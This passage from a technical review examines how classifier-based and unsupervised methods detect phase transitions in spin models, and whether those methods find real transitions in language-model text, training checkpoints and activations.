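| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The outer arms are the same in both cases, so all the information is in the middle. In general, for a range from a to b with a true boundary c, the accuracy for a trial boundary between a and c is

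P(c′) = 1 − min(c − c′, c′ − a)/(b − a).

The preprint divides by c − a, but accuracy over the whole data set requires dividing by b − a. The two minima of the W are equally deep only if c is in the middle of the range. With c = 0.2, for example, the minima are 0.9 and 0.6. If there are several transitions, each should produce its own peak, so van Nieuwenburg and colleagues suggest using the number of peaks to count the phases.

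They tried the method on three systems. On the Ising model, the middle peak was slightly displaced on a 10 by 10 grid and at the right temperature on a 20 by 20 one. The second system was the Kitaev chain, a quantum model with an exactly known transition. The classifier received ten numbers summarising the entanglement between the two halves of the chain. The peak was again in the right place, although PCA on the same numbers could already separate the phases. The third system was a chain of 12 quantum spins in random magnetic fields. PCA showed no clusters there, but the confusion curve had a peak where earlier work had placed the transition. When they replaced the data with random numbers, the W became a V, as expected.

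The procedure left some room for judgement. Van Nieuwenburg and colleagues write that the choice of training settings was essential, and that they stopped training when a clear W had formed. Stopping then makes the W weaker evidence of a transition than if they had fixed the training length in advance.

### Predicting the control parameter

Learning by confusion requires a new classifier for every trial boundary, which takes a lot of computation when there are two control parameters and the boundary is a curve. *Divergence of predictive model output as indication of phase transitions* (Schäfer and Lörch, 2018) trains only one network. The network receives a sample and predicts the value of the control parameter p that produced it. Training minimises the average squared error.

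In the example above, the network can distinguish the two phases but not different values of p within a phase. The prediction with the smallest squared error is then the average of p over the sample's phase, which is 0.25 for one phase and 0.75 for the other. If we plot the average prediction against the true value of p, the line is flat at 0.25 and jumps to 0.75 at the boundary, so its slope is zero except for a sharp peak at the transition. The slope has no peak if all samples look alike, because the network then always predicts 0.5 and the slope is zero throughout. It also has no peak if each sample reveals p exactly, because the slope is then 1 throughout.

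With several control parameters, the prediction error is a vector at each point of the phase diagram. Just inside a boundary, this vector points back towards the centre of its phase, so the vectors on the two sides of the boundary point away from each other. The field's divergence, which measures how strongly vectors spread out from a point, is therefore largest at the boundary. *Unsupervised Machine Learning Phase Classification for Falicov-Kimball Model* (2024) describes the same procedure for a model of electrons on a lattice, where the network predicts interaction strength and temperature together.

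Schäfer and Lörch generated Ising configurations on a 512 by 512 grid at 80 values of J/T between 0 and 2. The transition is at J/T = 0.44. Early in training, the network could do little more than distinguish the two phases, and the slope had a clear peak close to 0.44. After 60 passes through the data, its predictions were better because it could also distinguish temperatures within the ordered phase, but the peak was much smaller. A second peak had appeared at J/T of about 1, where there is no transition. Nearly all the spins are already aligned there, so the network again has difficulty distinguishing colder samples. Schäfer and Lörch write that a peak indicates a transition but does not prove one.

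*Interpretable and unsupervised phase classification* (2020) shows that, for an ideal network, the height of a peak reflects the average width of the two phases on either side, because the prediction jumps from the centre of one phase to the centre of the next. If phases occupy the ranges 0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.3 to 1, the predictions are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.65, so the jumps are 0.15 and 0.4. The second jump is larger only because the last phase covers more of the chosen range than the first.

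### What the score measures

Arnold and colleagues, who look for transitions in the output of language models, treat such scores as distances between probability distributions. The simplest case is a classifier that sees equal numbers of samples from two distributions, P and Q. When it sees a sample x, its best strategy is to guess whichever distribution makes x more likely. The highest possible accuracy is therefore

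½ Σ max(P(x), Q(x)) = ½ (1 + D), where D = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

D is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Suppose one coin lands heads half the time and another 70 per cent of the time. The distance between them is 0.2, and someone who sees a single toss can identify the coin with an accuracy of at most 0.6.

A real network may do worse than this limit but, apart from sampling noise, can't do better. Learning by confusion therefore estimates how different the samples below the trial boundary are from those above it. In the original scheme the two groups usually have different sizes, which produces the high outer arms of the W. Equal-sized windows on either side of the trial boundary remove those arms.

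As the windows narrow, the score becomes a measure of how fast the distribution changes. The standard measure of this rate is the Fisher information,

F(p) = Σ P(x|p) [∂ ln P(x|p)/∂p]².

When the parameter values of two distributions differ by a small amount Δ, distances that involve only smooth functions of the two probabilities come out as a constant times F Δ², where F is the Fisher information. The constant is 1/8 for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which determines the best score a classifier can get if the score depends on its stated probabilities and not just on its guesses. The total variation distance shrinks in proportion to Δ instead, because the absolute value in its formula has a kink. It measures the average size of the change, while Fisher information uses the average square.

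The Fisher information F also limits the third method. The slope of the average prediction equals the covariance between the prediction and ∂ ln P(x|p)/∂p, so it can't exceed √F times the standard deviation of the predictions at that value of p.

None of these formulas refers to phases. Suppose, for example, that each sample is a single number, equal to the control parameter plus random noise of up to 0.1 in either direction. The data change steadily and there is no transition. The best accuracy is 0.95 for every trial boundary that isn't near an end of the range, so the middle of the curve is flat. Now suppose the number rises twice as fast over one stretch of the range. The best accuracy for trial boundaries well inside this stretch is 0.975, so the curve has a bump there. The classifier has correctly found where the data change fastest, but the change is still smooth.

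For a magnet, we can work out the Fisher information exactly. A configuration with energy E has probability e^(−E/T)/Z, where Z is the sum of e^(−E/T) over all configurations. The derivative of its logarithm with respect to T is (E − ⟨E⟩)/T², where ⟨E⟩ is the average energy. Squaring this and averaging gives

F(T) = (variance of E)/T⁴ = C/T²,

where C is the heat capacity, the specific heat multiplied by the size of the system. An ideal detector of this kind would therefore rediscover a curve that physicists have measured since long before neural networks. It works on the Ising model because the heat capacity has its peak at the transition.

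The probability formula depends on the configuration only through its energy E, so E contains all the information in a sample about its temperature. For samples in thermal equilibrium, the best possible classifier for any trial boundary therefore compares E with a threshold.

### Networks that follow the wrong quantity

Suchsland and Wessel (2018), in *Parameter diagnostics of phases and phase transition learning by neural networks*, tested what networks use to classify samples. They chose a physical quantity, such as the energy, and sorted the samples without a network by whether that quantity was above or below a threshold. They repeated this for every trial boundary and compared the resulting curve with the network's confusion curve. If the curves had the same shape, the network was probably using that quantity or something close to it.

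On a 32 by 32 Ising grid, the network's curve closely followed the curve for energy, as expected from the argument above. Above the critical temperature, energy also gave higher accuracy than magnetisation, because magnetisation hardly changes there. Following energy instead of magnetisation did no harm, since both quantities change fastest near the transition.

In the two-dimensional XY model, a model of arrows, the transition occurs at a temperature of 0.893, where vortex pairs separate. The specific heat peaks at about 1.1, where the number of vortices grows fastest, and has no peak at the transition. Suchsland and Wessel trained a convolutional network on arrow configurations at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.6. Its confusion curve was so shallow at low temperatures that they couldn't identify a clear maximum. The curve had roughly the same shape as the one for energy, and the network's output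 changed fastest near the specific heat peak. About half of the network's filters measured differences between neighbouring arrows, from which the network could estimate the energy.

Suchsland and Wessel then calculated the vortices and used those as the input. This gave a clear W, but its peak was still above the transition temperature. The network had learned the density of vortices, which also changes fastest near 1.1. A user who didn't already know the transition temperature could have mistaken the peak for it. Suchsland and Wessel expect the error to persist in larger systems, because the temperature where vortex density changes fastest differs from the transition temperature even in an infinite system.

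They also suggest that deeper networks might be less vulnerable to this problem. But for raw arrows in thermal equilibrium, no classifier can outperform an energy threshold, so a better network should follow the energy more closely.

A classifier's results also depend on how the simulation produces its samples. A simulation that flips one spin at a time sometimes leaves a cold Ising grid split into two large domains, one up and one down. Suchsland and Wessel found that a network trained without these split grids misclassified all of them because it relied on the magnetisation. A convolutional network trained on data that included them reached 99 per cent accuracy overall. At low trial boundaries it also did better than the energy threshold, which is possible because the split grids are not in thermal equilibrium.

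### Dependence on the starting weights

The argument about distances assumes that the network comes close to the best possible accuracy. In *Many-body localization and delocalization in large quantum chains*, Doggen, Schindler and colleagues (2018) describe a case where training was too unreliable for this assumption to hold. They simulated chains of up to 100 quantum spins in random magnetic fields. The initial pattern of alternating spins gradually fades when the fields are weak but seems to persist indefinitely when they are strong, which physicists call many-body localisation. The control parameter is the disorder strength, W, and each sample records every spin's behaviour over a period of time.

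Doggen and colleagues first labelled the extremes, W = 2 and W = 8, and the network told these apart with more than 99 per cent accuracy. For chains of 100 spins, it still classified samples as localised down to a W of about 4.5, below which its confidence declined gradually. They warn that the halfway point of this decline would be too low an estimate of the transition. The chain already looks almost localised at the transition, so the transition should be near the W where confidence starts to fall.

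Learning by confusion gave no consistent W shape, even for the longest chains. Networks trained with the same trial boundary but different random starting weights reached very different accuracies, so Doggen and colleagues trained 100 networks for each boundary. For boundaries between W = 3.25 and W = 5.5, the accuracies formed two groups. They interpret one group as networks that had learned to recognise localised behaviour and the other as networks that had learned to recognise its absence. They place the transition at about W = 5, where the two groups are equally common.

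This agrees with their estimate of 5 or slightly higher from the decay of the initial pattern. But they arrived at the rule about equally common groups by interpreting the results afterwards, when they already had the other estimate to compare it with. With only one run for each trial boundary, the curve would have mixed the two groups at random, and its highest point could have been almost anywhere in the disputed range. Van Nieuwenburg and colleagues had obtained a clean W for a related chain, but they used a different model and far fewer spins, and they stopped training once the W was visible.

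### Pattern changes and mixed phases

Even a perfectly trained network can mark boundaries that a physicist wouldn't count as phase transitions. *Interpretable and unsupervised phase classification* examines the prediction-based method on the lattice model of electrons, in the limit where each parameter value produces one fixed pattern. An ideal network then marks a boundary wherever the patterns at neighbouring parameter values can't be turned into each other by shifting, rotating or reflecting. It marks a slight rearrangement of the pattern in the same way as a complete change in the type of order. Corte and colleagues similarly describe learning by confusion as detecting transitions "or at least significant pattern variations" that suggest a transition.

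Learning by confusion is less accurate at a discontinuous transition when the two phases coexist. These transitions should be the easiest to find, since the data change completely from one phase to the other, but in a finite system samples of both phases occur at the same parameter value close to the transition. If the samples between 0.4 and 0.6 are split evenly between the phases in the example with a boundary at 0.5, then for a trial boundary of 0.5 a twentieth of the data is in the first phase but labelled 1, and another twentieth is in the second phase but labelled 0. The accuracy is therefore 0.9 instead of 1.

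If we move the trial boundary to 0.45, we mislabel fewer samples from the second phase but more from the first, and the total stays the same. The accuracy is 0.9 for every trial boundary from 0.4 to 0.6. The W now has a flat top, so we can't use it to locate the transition within that interval.

An even mixture across the whole interval is the worst case. If the share of the first phase falls steadily from 100 per cent at 0.4 to zero at 0.6, the peak returns at 0.5 with a height of 0.95. Simulations can cause a further error, because a system that starts in one phase may stay in it well past the transition. The boundary then appears too high in an upward sweep and too low in a downward one, and the classifier cannot detect this.

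### Five detectors on experimental data

Most of these tests used simulations of models with known answers. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter*, the 2026 study that applied five detectors to the same data, used measurements from two experiments with arrays of atoms that act as quantum spins. The control parameter was effectively time, because the experimenters took snapshots while gradually changing the fields acting on the spins.

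One detector used learning by confusion, and another predicted the control parameter. Two others reduced the dimension of the snapshots, one with PCA and the other with UMAP, a nonlinear method that tries to keep similar samples close together, and then applied k-means. The fifth, distance learning, trained a network to estimate a distance between the distributions of snapshots at every pair of times, then grouped the times.

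In the experiment on a 6 by 7 array, all five detectors placed a transition between 0.5 and 0.75 microseconds, where the spins develop magnetic order. The other experiment took snapshots from 0.6 to 6 microseconds of an 8 by 8 array that behaves like an Ising model. Its spins all start out pointing the same way. The array first leaves this state through a smooth crossover, and later undergoes a true phase transition into an antiferromagnetic state, where neighbouring spins point in opposite directions. Four detectors showed a change at about 1.1 microseconds. Learning by confusion gave 0.9, with a range from 0.8 to 1.2, because its peak was broad and moved when the researchers changed the starting weights or training settings.

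All five found the crossover but missed the phase transition, although it was visible in several simple averages over pairs of spins. Separate calculations put the transition at about 3.2 microseconds for a 6 by 6 array and 2.6 microseconds for a 10 by 10 array.

The five methods are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Prediction, distance learning and learning by confusion all respond to how fast the distribution of snapshots changes, so they should agree about where it changes fastest. For PCA and UMAP, the researchers report the smallest number of clusters that isolated the earliest snapshots, a choice that favours the early change. They didn't use the later clusters because those did not follow the order of the sweep.

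The researchers learned which change they had found only by examining TetrisCNN, a classifier designed to be interpretable. Its internal values correspond to averages over small patterns of spins, and its training penalises any pattern it doesn't need. They labelled the snapshots as before or after 1.1 microseconds and trained the network to tell them apart. The trained network kept only one pattern, the single spin, and classified each snapshot by comparing the average of all its spins with a threshold. This average measures the loss of the initial alignment, not antiferromagnetic order.

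In the 6 by 7 array, the most useful quantities for classification again differed from the order parameter. Each snapshot records the spins along one of two directions, and the order parameter depends on only one of these directions. Networks trained on snapshots along that direction classified 70 per cent of test snapshots correctly, compared with 91 per cent for networks trained on the other direction.

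The study leaves open why such different methods all pick out the crossover rather than the transition in the Ising experiment. It raises the possibility that the crossover is sharper, since the small array and limited sweep time smear out the transition. It also cites a recent graph-theory method reported to find a change consistent with the onset of antiferromagnetic order.

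## Do these methods find transitions in the text a language model writes?

Physicists train classifiers because they usually can't calculate how probable a given sample is at each value of the control parameter. For a language model, they can, because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. For example, a text of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.01. Repeating the calculation at another sampling temperature or checkpoint shows which setting makes the text more likely. These probabilities are enough to construct an ideal classifier without training one.

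Arnold and colleagues based their 2024 detector on this calculation. It has four steps.

1. Choose evenly spaced values of the control parameter and generate thousands of texts at each value from the same prompt.
2. Pick a trial point between two neighbouring values and take the L nearest values on either side as its left and right windows.
3. For every text x from these windows, calculate its average probability over the left window, P(x), and over the right window, Q(x).
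4. Give the text a score of (P − Q)/(P + Q) if it came from the left window and (Q − P)/(P + Q) if it came from the right, then average the scores.

With equal numbers of texts from each side, the average estimates

D = ½ Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / (P(x) + Q(x)),

which runs from 0 to 1, like the total variation distance. Squaring makes small differences count for little. A fair coin and one that lands heads 70 per cent of the time have a total variation distance of 0.2, but D is only about 0.04. For neighbouring settings, D is proportional to the Fisher information.

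Arnold and colleagues ran the detector on four Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. For Mistral and Llama, they tested both the base model, which only continues text, and a version trained further to follow instructions or chat. They lacked the computing power to test larger models, and each output was only ten tokens long.

### A number in the prompt

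In the simplest experiment, Arnold and colleagues asked models whether an integer was larger than 42, true or false, and varied the integer. The curves had a clear peak at 42 for the instruction-tuned Mistral and Llama models and were flat for all the base models. They also replaced 42 with other numbers and reworded the question. In these results, presented on a poster, the peak always appeared half a step above or below the number in the question.

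Arnold and colleagues conclude that the tuned models seem able to order integers and the base models do not. The peak supports the slightly weaker claim that the tuned models' answers change at 42, since a model that gave the wrong answer on both sides of 42 would produce the same peak. The flat curves are also weak evidence that the base models can't order integers, because a base model may continue the prompt without answering it. The detector's advantage is that it doesn't need a scoring rule for the answers.

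They also used a single integer as the whole prompt. All the Pythia models then showed a peak between 2020 and 2021. The likely cause is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Pythia's tokenizer encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token and numbers from 2021 upwards as two. The Llama and Mistral tokenizers split numbers by rules that don't depend on how common a number is, and those models had no peak there. A more direct test would be to give Pythia the number 2020 split into two tokens.

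This peak is statistically real, because Pythia's output does change at 2021. But the change comes from how the software encodes the input, so it would be of little interest to someone looking for a new ability. Both Mistral models and the base Llama model had a smaller peak around 2023 and 2024, which Arnold and colleagues tentatively attribute to the end of the training data.

The poster includes a similar experiment on Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. Stable Diffusion doesn't provide the probability of an image, so the researchers trained a classifier and used learning by confusion. They asked Stable Diffusion for the "technology of the year" for a range of years, and the classifier's error dipped between 1929 and 1930, in the 1990s, and between 2021 and 2022. The last dip may mark the end of the training data, but there is no independent answer to check any of the three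 dips against.

### Sampling temperature

To test the effect of sampling temperature, Arnold and colleagues gave Pythia 70M a sentence fragment from a public collection of web text and generated 20,480 continuations at each temperature. D had one peak near T = 0.02 and another near 0.5. They interpret these peaks as the boundaries of a sensible phase, with a frozen phase below it, where the model nearly always writes the same thing, and a random phase above it. Other prompts gave quite different curves, though many had a peak around T = 1, one far below it, or both.

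They compared these peaks with the heat capacity, which is the rate at which the average energy of the text rises with temperature. They defined the energy of a text x as −ln P(x) at T = 1, so improbable texts have high energy. The extremes of the heat capacity curve lay close to the peaks in D. Near zero temperature, however, the heat capacity was negative. In a magnet in equilibrium, it is proportional to the variance of the energy, so it can't be negative.

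The exact link between Fisher information and heat capacity that holds for a magnet doesn't carry over to generated text, because a language model chooses one token at a time. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and that A has ten equally likely continuations while B has only one. At T = 0, the model always chooses A and produces a text with probability 0.06, although the text that starts with B has probability 0.4. The average energy is 2.8 at T = 0 and 2.1 at T = 1, so raising the temperature lowers the average energy.

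The peak at 0.5 may not mark a phase transition. Arnold and colleagues found a similar peak in a simple model that picks each word according to its overall frequency and ignores every other word. The words in such a model don't interact, so it can't have a collective transition like that of a magnet. Arnold and colleagues compare the peak to the Schottky anomaly, a bump in heat capacity in systems with a finite number of energy levels, and suggest that "crossover" is the better term.

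This kind of change can occur even in the choice of a single token. Suppose one sensible token has a score 13.8 higher than each of 50,000 others. The model chooses it 95 per cent of the time at T = 1, 45 per cent at 1.3 and 10 per cent at 1.6. Each of the other tokens is still very unlikely, but there are so many that their combined probability rises from 5 to 90 per cent over this fairly narrow range of temperatures.

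Varying the length of the text can help separate such a change from a collective one. If words are independent, the heat capacity per word is the same for a text of ten words as for one of a thousand. In the poster's results for Pythia 70M, the transition in heat capacity per token sharpens and moves towards T = 1 as the output gets longer. The transition therefore appeared at 0.5 partly because the outputs stopped after ten tokens, and the word-frequency baseline does not explain the sharpening. Arnold and colleagues call these results preliminary. They also found signs of the transition in Pythia models with up to a billion weights, using outputs of 50 tokens.

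### Training steps

The third control parameter was training time. Arnold and colleagues label it in epochs, which normally means complete passes through the training data, but they must mean training steps, because they took one checkpoint per thousand "epochs" and Pythia's checkpoints are numbered by step.

They gave each checkpoint 20 passages of web text and seven very short prompts, such as "I", "?" and an empty string. With six checkpoints in each window, the average D peaked at the start of training and again near step 80,000. They also applied the detector to the weights, by comparing histograms of each attention layer's weights across checkpoints. Different layers had peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 80,000. The match at 80,000 suggests a connection between weights and output, but it could be a coincidence, because the weights had peaks at four places.

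When the researchers narrowed the windows to a single checkpoint, the short prompts gave clear peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. At each peak, the output changed drastically for one checkpoint and then returned to roughly what it had been, which they confirmed by comparing the checkpoints on either side. The peaks therefore don't separate two phases of behaviour, and it is unknown whether they are related to the changes in the weights.

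Wider windows make such outliers less prominent. If one checkpoint's texts don't overlap at all with those of its neighbours, D is 1 with windows of one checkpoint but only about 0.09 with windows of six. A complete and lasting change would give a D of 1 with either window size. An outlier still raises D a little, and one of them is near step 80,000, so the peak there in the wide-window curve needs the same check before anyone treats it as a lasting change.

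The checkpoint spacing also hides changes. In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024, revised 2026), Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima used earlier Pythia checkpoints and found two separate changes in generated text, at about steps 100 and 1,000. On a grid with one point per thousand steps, both would merge into the large peak at the start.

### Is the change with temperature a true phase transition?

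A physicist would settle whether there is a transition by increasing the size of the system, and the natural measure of size for generated text is length. Without that test, the shape of a curve is weak evidence of a transition. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) reports that the energy per token in Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion weights changes with temperature much as it does at the Ising model's continuous transition, as the output goes from meaningful to nonsensical. But the word-frequency baseline shows that a bump in the heat capacity can appear without any interactions.

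In a conference abstract, *Generative Criticality in Large Language Model Temperature Scaling*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) treat the vectors that represent a text's tokens as spins on a chain. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, the susceptibility peaked sharply near a characteristic temperature. The intrinsic dimension was lowest near the same temperature, a pattern also seen in the Ising and XY models. They caution that a model writing token by token is not in equilibrium.

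Nakaishi and colleagues make the most detailed case for a true transition. They generated 10,000 texts for each length and temperature with Pythia 160M, then used standard software to replace each word with one of 18 part-of-speech tags. They mainly measured how the presence of a proper noun at one position correlates with the presence of another some distance later. At a temperature of 0.4, the correlation levelled off above zero, so distant parts of a text remained related. At a temperature of 1.6, it fell quickly toward zero. At a temperature of 1, it fell in proportion to distance^(−0.2). This is a power law, the pattern physicists expect at a critical point.

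To test the effect of length, they calculated

τ = N(⟨m²⟩ − ⟨m⟩²),

where N is the number of tags in a text, m is the fraction that are proper nouns, and the angle brackets mean an average over texts. This is the susceptibility of a magnet with m in place of the magnetisation. If each tag is independently a proper noun with probability 0.2, τ is 0.16 at any length. If half the texts get stuck in a pattern with 10 per cent proper nouns and half in one with 30 per cent, τ is N/100 and grows without limit.

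In Pythia's texts, τ grew in proportion to text length at temperatures below about 1 and levelled off at higher temperatures. Nakaishi and colleagues conclude that a true transition occurs near T = 1, between a repetitive phase and an incoherent one. They found the same pattern in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights and in models of five other languages. They also found it when they discarded the tags and recorded only which characters were spaces.

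They also applied PCA to the average frequency of each tag at each position in the text, at 20 temperatures. The frequencies settled into one of two states, depending on whether the temperature was above or below the transition, and took longest to settle near it. The first component gave the most weight to proper nouns, which supports their choice of what to measure.

In the repetitive phase, loops appear as peaks in a text's frequency spectrum. A repeated phrase of nine tags, for example, produces peaks at multiples of 1/9. The number of distinct peaks grew in proportion to text length, so longer texts revealed a greater variety of loops. During training, τ started to grow with text length at step 128, but this variety appeared only around step 1,000. Before that, models sampled at low temperature mostly repeated a single token.

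Nakaishi and colleagues also argue that human language itself is critical, partly because the model predicts real text best at the final checkpoint and at T = 1. But training minimises prediction error at T = 1, so a well-trained model should do best there whether or not that temperature is critical.

### Power laws without a critical point

The other evidence for the claim about human language is that its correlations also follow a power law. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, show that a power law doesn't require a critical temperature. They built an artificial language with 16 symbols. Each text starts with one symbol at the top of a tree, which produces two symbols, each of which produces two more, and so on for ten levels, giving 1,024 tokens. They could calculate the exact probability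 of each next token, so they could vary the sampling temperature with no errors from training a network.

The mutual information between tokens, meaning how much knowing one token helps predict another, followed an approximate power law at every temperature tested. The exponent changed smoothly with temperature, and there was no sign of the levelling-off of an ordered phase or the rapid decay of a disordered one. At high temperatures, though, sampling noise left as few as three levels of the tree to fit.

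The tree explains the power law if the correlation between two tokens is multiplied by a factor q < 1 for every branch on the path that joins them. In a binary tree, doubling the distance between tokens adds about two branches to the path, so it multiplies the correlation by q². A quantity that falls by the same factor at every doubling follows a power law, and here the correlation decays with exponent −2 log₂ q. Temperature changes q and therefore the exponent, but the decay is still a power law.

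This result weakens the argument that power laws imply criticality. It does less to weaken the evidence for a transition in Pythia, because that evidence rests mainly on the growth of τ. But the same reasoning complicates that evidence too. If correlations fall as a power of distance, τ grows without limit when the exponent is below 1 and approaches a constant when it is above 1. In the tree, q = 0.8 gives an exponent of 0.64 and q = 0.6 gives 1.47. A smooth change in the exponent can therefore stop τ from growing without changing the form of the correlations. The levelling-off at T = 0.4 is better evidence of an ordered phase, because the tree model doesn't reproduce it. Kühn and Rosenow say their result doesn't rule out critical behaviour in real language models.

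Other theoretical work shows that artificial languages can have true transitions, but the temperature in these models is a property of the grammar, not the sampling temperature. In *Phase structure of the Random Language Model*, Giorlandino, De Giuli and Goldt (2026) study grammars with random rules, where a temperature-like parameter ε controls how evenly the grammar uses its rules. They find a series of transitions at fixed values of x = ε ln N as the number of hidden symbols N goes to infinity. At x = 1, symbols produced by the same rule start to correlate. At x = 1/2, some symbols become more common than others, and at x = 1/8 the text loses most of its randomness. The size of the system here is the number of hidden symbols, not the length of the text. Going from 40 hidden symbols to 1,600 only doubles ln N, which helps to explain why earlier simulations could not identify a single critical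 temperature.

Toji, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions*, let each symbol in a growing sentence change to match its immediate neighbours. A one-dimensional chain with such short-range interactions normally has no transition, but their simulations, with sentences of up to 4,096 symbols, indicate a BKT-type transition, with power-law correlations throughout the cold phase and not just at the transition. Toji and colleagues suggest this could happen because symbols now far apart may have been neighbours when the sentence was short. A transformer adds tokens only at the end, never between existing ones, so this mechanism doesn't carry over directly to the texts in Nakaishi and colleagues' study.

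The repetitive phase also might not survive in much longer texts. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured how GPT-2 and Pythia escape from repetition loops. At each token, the chance of escape is roughly e^(−Δ/T), where T is the temperature and Δ is the gap in score between the repeated token and its best competitor. This gap widens as the loop continues, then levels off. A model is therefore likely to escape within N tokens if T is above about Δ/ln N. With a gap of 7, this threshold is 1.5 for 100 tokens and 0.76 for 10,000.

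If the gap always stops widening, a model at any temperature above zero will eventually leave a given loop. In cold texts, τ might then stop growing at some length beyond the thousand or so tags over which Nakaishi and colleagues measured correlations, and the apparent transition would be a crossover. But τ might also keep growing, because a model that leaves one loop can fall into another. Nakaishi and colleagues note that some modern models rarely repeat themselves even well below T = 1, and suggest that these models would repeat themselves only in texts longer than people normally ask for.

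## What becomes harder when the data are a network's activations?

A language model doesn't assign probabilities to its own internal vectors, so the calculation that Arnold and colleagues used on generated text can't be applied to activations. Finding a transition there means going back to trained classifiers or to unsupervised methods such as PCA. Both have problems that are mild or absent in a grid of spins.

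### When every sample is easy to place

Learning by confusion relies on samples from the same phase looking alike, so that the classifier does badly when the proposed boundary is wrong. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two groups of samples can overlap almost completely in every coordinate and still be easy to tell apart. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations per token, and each one varies independently from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 1. Between one checkpoint and the next, the average of every activation shifts by 0.1. Someone who sees only one activation can hardly tell neighbouring checkpoints apart. The best rule is a threshold halfway between the two averages, which is right 52 per cent of the time. But the distance between the centres of the two clouds is

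√(4,096 × 0.1²) = 6.4,

while the spread of each cloud along the line between the centres is still 1. A threshold halfway along that line is 3.2 standard deviations from each centre, so it is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

If we run learning by confusion on 100 such checkpoints, with the averages drifting steadily in the same direction, the hardest samples to classify are those from the two checkpoints next to the trial boundary. The classifier gets even these right 99.9 per cent of the time, so its accuracy is close to 1 for every trial boundary. The curve is therefore flat instead of a W or a V, and the slow drift looks like a transition at every boundary.

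A real transition would not be visible in this line. Even if the shift between checkpoints 50 and 51 were ten times larger than the others, accuracy on the samples next to that boundary would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The same problem can occur in a mild form with magnets, where Schäfer and Lörch's peak shrank with longer training.

A classifier needs little data to exploit such a drift. If it averages 100 samples from each of two neighbouring checkpoints and assigns every new sample to the nearer average, it is right about 97 per cent of the time. Its score on the training samples is even less informative, because in 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can almost always separate 4,097 points, however they are labelled. Researchers therefore have to score the classifier on samples it has not seen.

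How badly this affects a real network depends on how large the drift is compared with the natural spread in each direction. If only 100 of the 4,096 activations shift, the distance is 1 and the best accuracy is 69 per cent, so accuracy can still rise to a peak. But real activations don't all vary by the same amount. In a direction where samples differ by only 0.01, a shift of 0.1 is ten standard deviations, and a classifier can be nearly perfect using that direction alone.

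One remedy is to replace accuracy with a measure that has no ceiling, such as the distance in standard deviations. This would still distinguish the ordinary shift of 6.4 from the large one of 64, but it would also respond to anything else that changes the speed of the drift, including a planned change in the size of the training updates. Another remedy is to use a weaker classifier or fewer dimensions, but then the researcher has to decide which changes the detector is allowed to miss.

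### Coordinates that move during training

The activation at a given position in a layer has no fixed meaning across checkpoints, because a network's internal coordinates can change while what it computes stays the same. In samples from a magnet, by contrast, each position holds the spin at the same site at every temperature.

Suppose a layer produces the vector (3, 1) for some input, and the next layer calculates a score by multiplying the entries by 2 and 0 and adding the results, which gives 6. If training rotates both the vector and the multipliers by 90 degrees, they become (−1, 3) and (0, 2), and the score is still 6. The scores for all other inputs also stay the same, so the network behaves exactly as before, even though nearly all its activations have changed and a classifier could easily use them to tell the two versions apart.

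The length of activation vectors can also change without affecting the output. Most transformers rescale each token's vector to a standard size before a layer processes it, so the output would stay the same if every vector in the residual stream doubled in length.

There is no reason to expect two networks that start from different random weights to share coordinates. Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run are much more alike because each starts from the previous one's weights. Their coordinates should drift only gradually, but even that is enough to flatten the confusion curve.

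Researchers can avoid the problem by using summaries that don't change under rotation. One is the participation ratio, the effective number of directions along which the vectors vary. It depends only on the variances along the principal components, which rotation doesn't change. Rescaling the vectors doesn't change the ratio either, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Song and colleagues built their phase diagram from this ratio and a second number that also doesn't change under rotation.

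Similarity indices are another option. They compare how two checkpoints arrange the same set of texts. After subtracting the average vector, we multiply the activation vectors of each pair of texts entry by entry and add up the results, which gives a table K for the first checkpoint and L for the second. Rotating all the vectors at one checkpoint doesn't change its table. A common index, centred kernel alignment, is

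Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where the sums run over all pairs of texts. It is 1 if the two arrangements match apart from rotation and overall scale, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

These summaries discard a lot of information. The participation ratio, for example, doesn't depend on which prompt produced which point. If a model refuses one half of a set of prompts at one checkpoint and the other half at a later one, the cloud of activations can keep its shape, and the ratio won't change. A similarity index can detect this change because it compares the checkpoints prompt by prompt.

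The similarity index and the participation ratio both give most weight to the directions with the largest variance. Suppose the activations vary along just two directions, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and the direction with the smaller standard deviation determines whether the model answers yes or no. If training completely reshuffles the texts along that direction and leaves the other alone, the similarity index is 0.9999 and the participation ratio stays at 1.02, so neither would reveal that the model's answers had been reshuffled too.

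It is unclear how often low-variance directions matter this much. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, a research agenda based on how physicists simplify systems with many scales, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) take low variance as one sign that a network treats a direction as irrelevant to a given task. If they are right, ignoring such directions may do little harm for that task. But they also point out that PCA and clustering have their own cut-offs, and argue that a good cut-off should match the finest scale at which the network has learned any structure.

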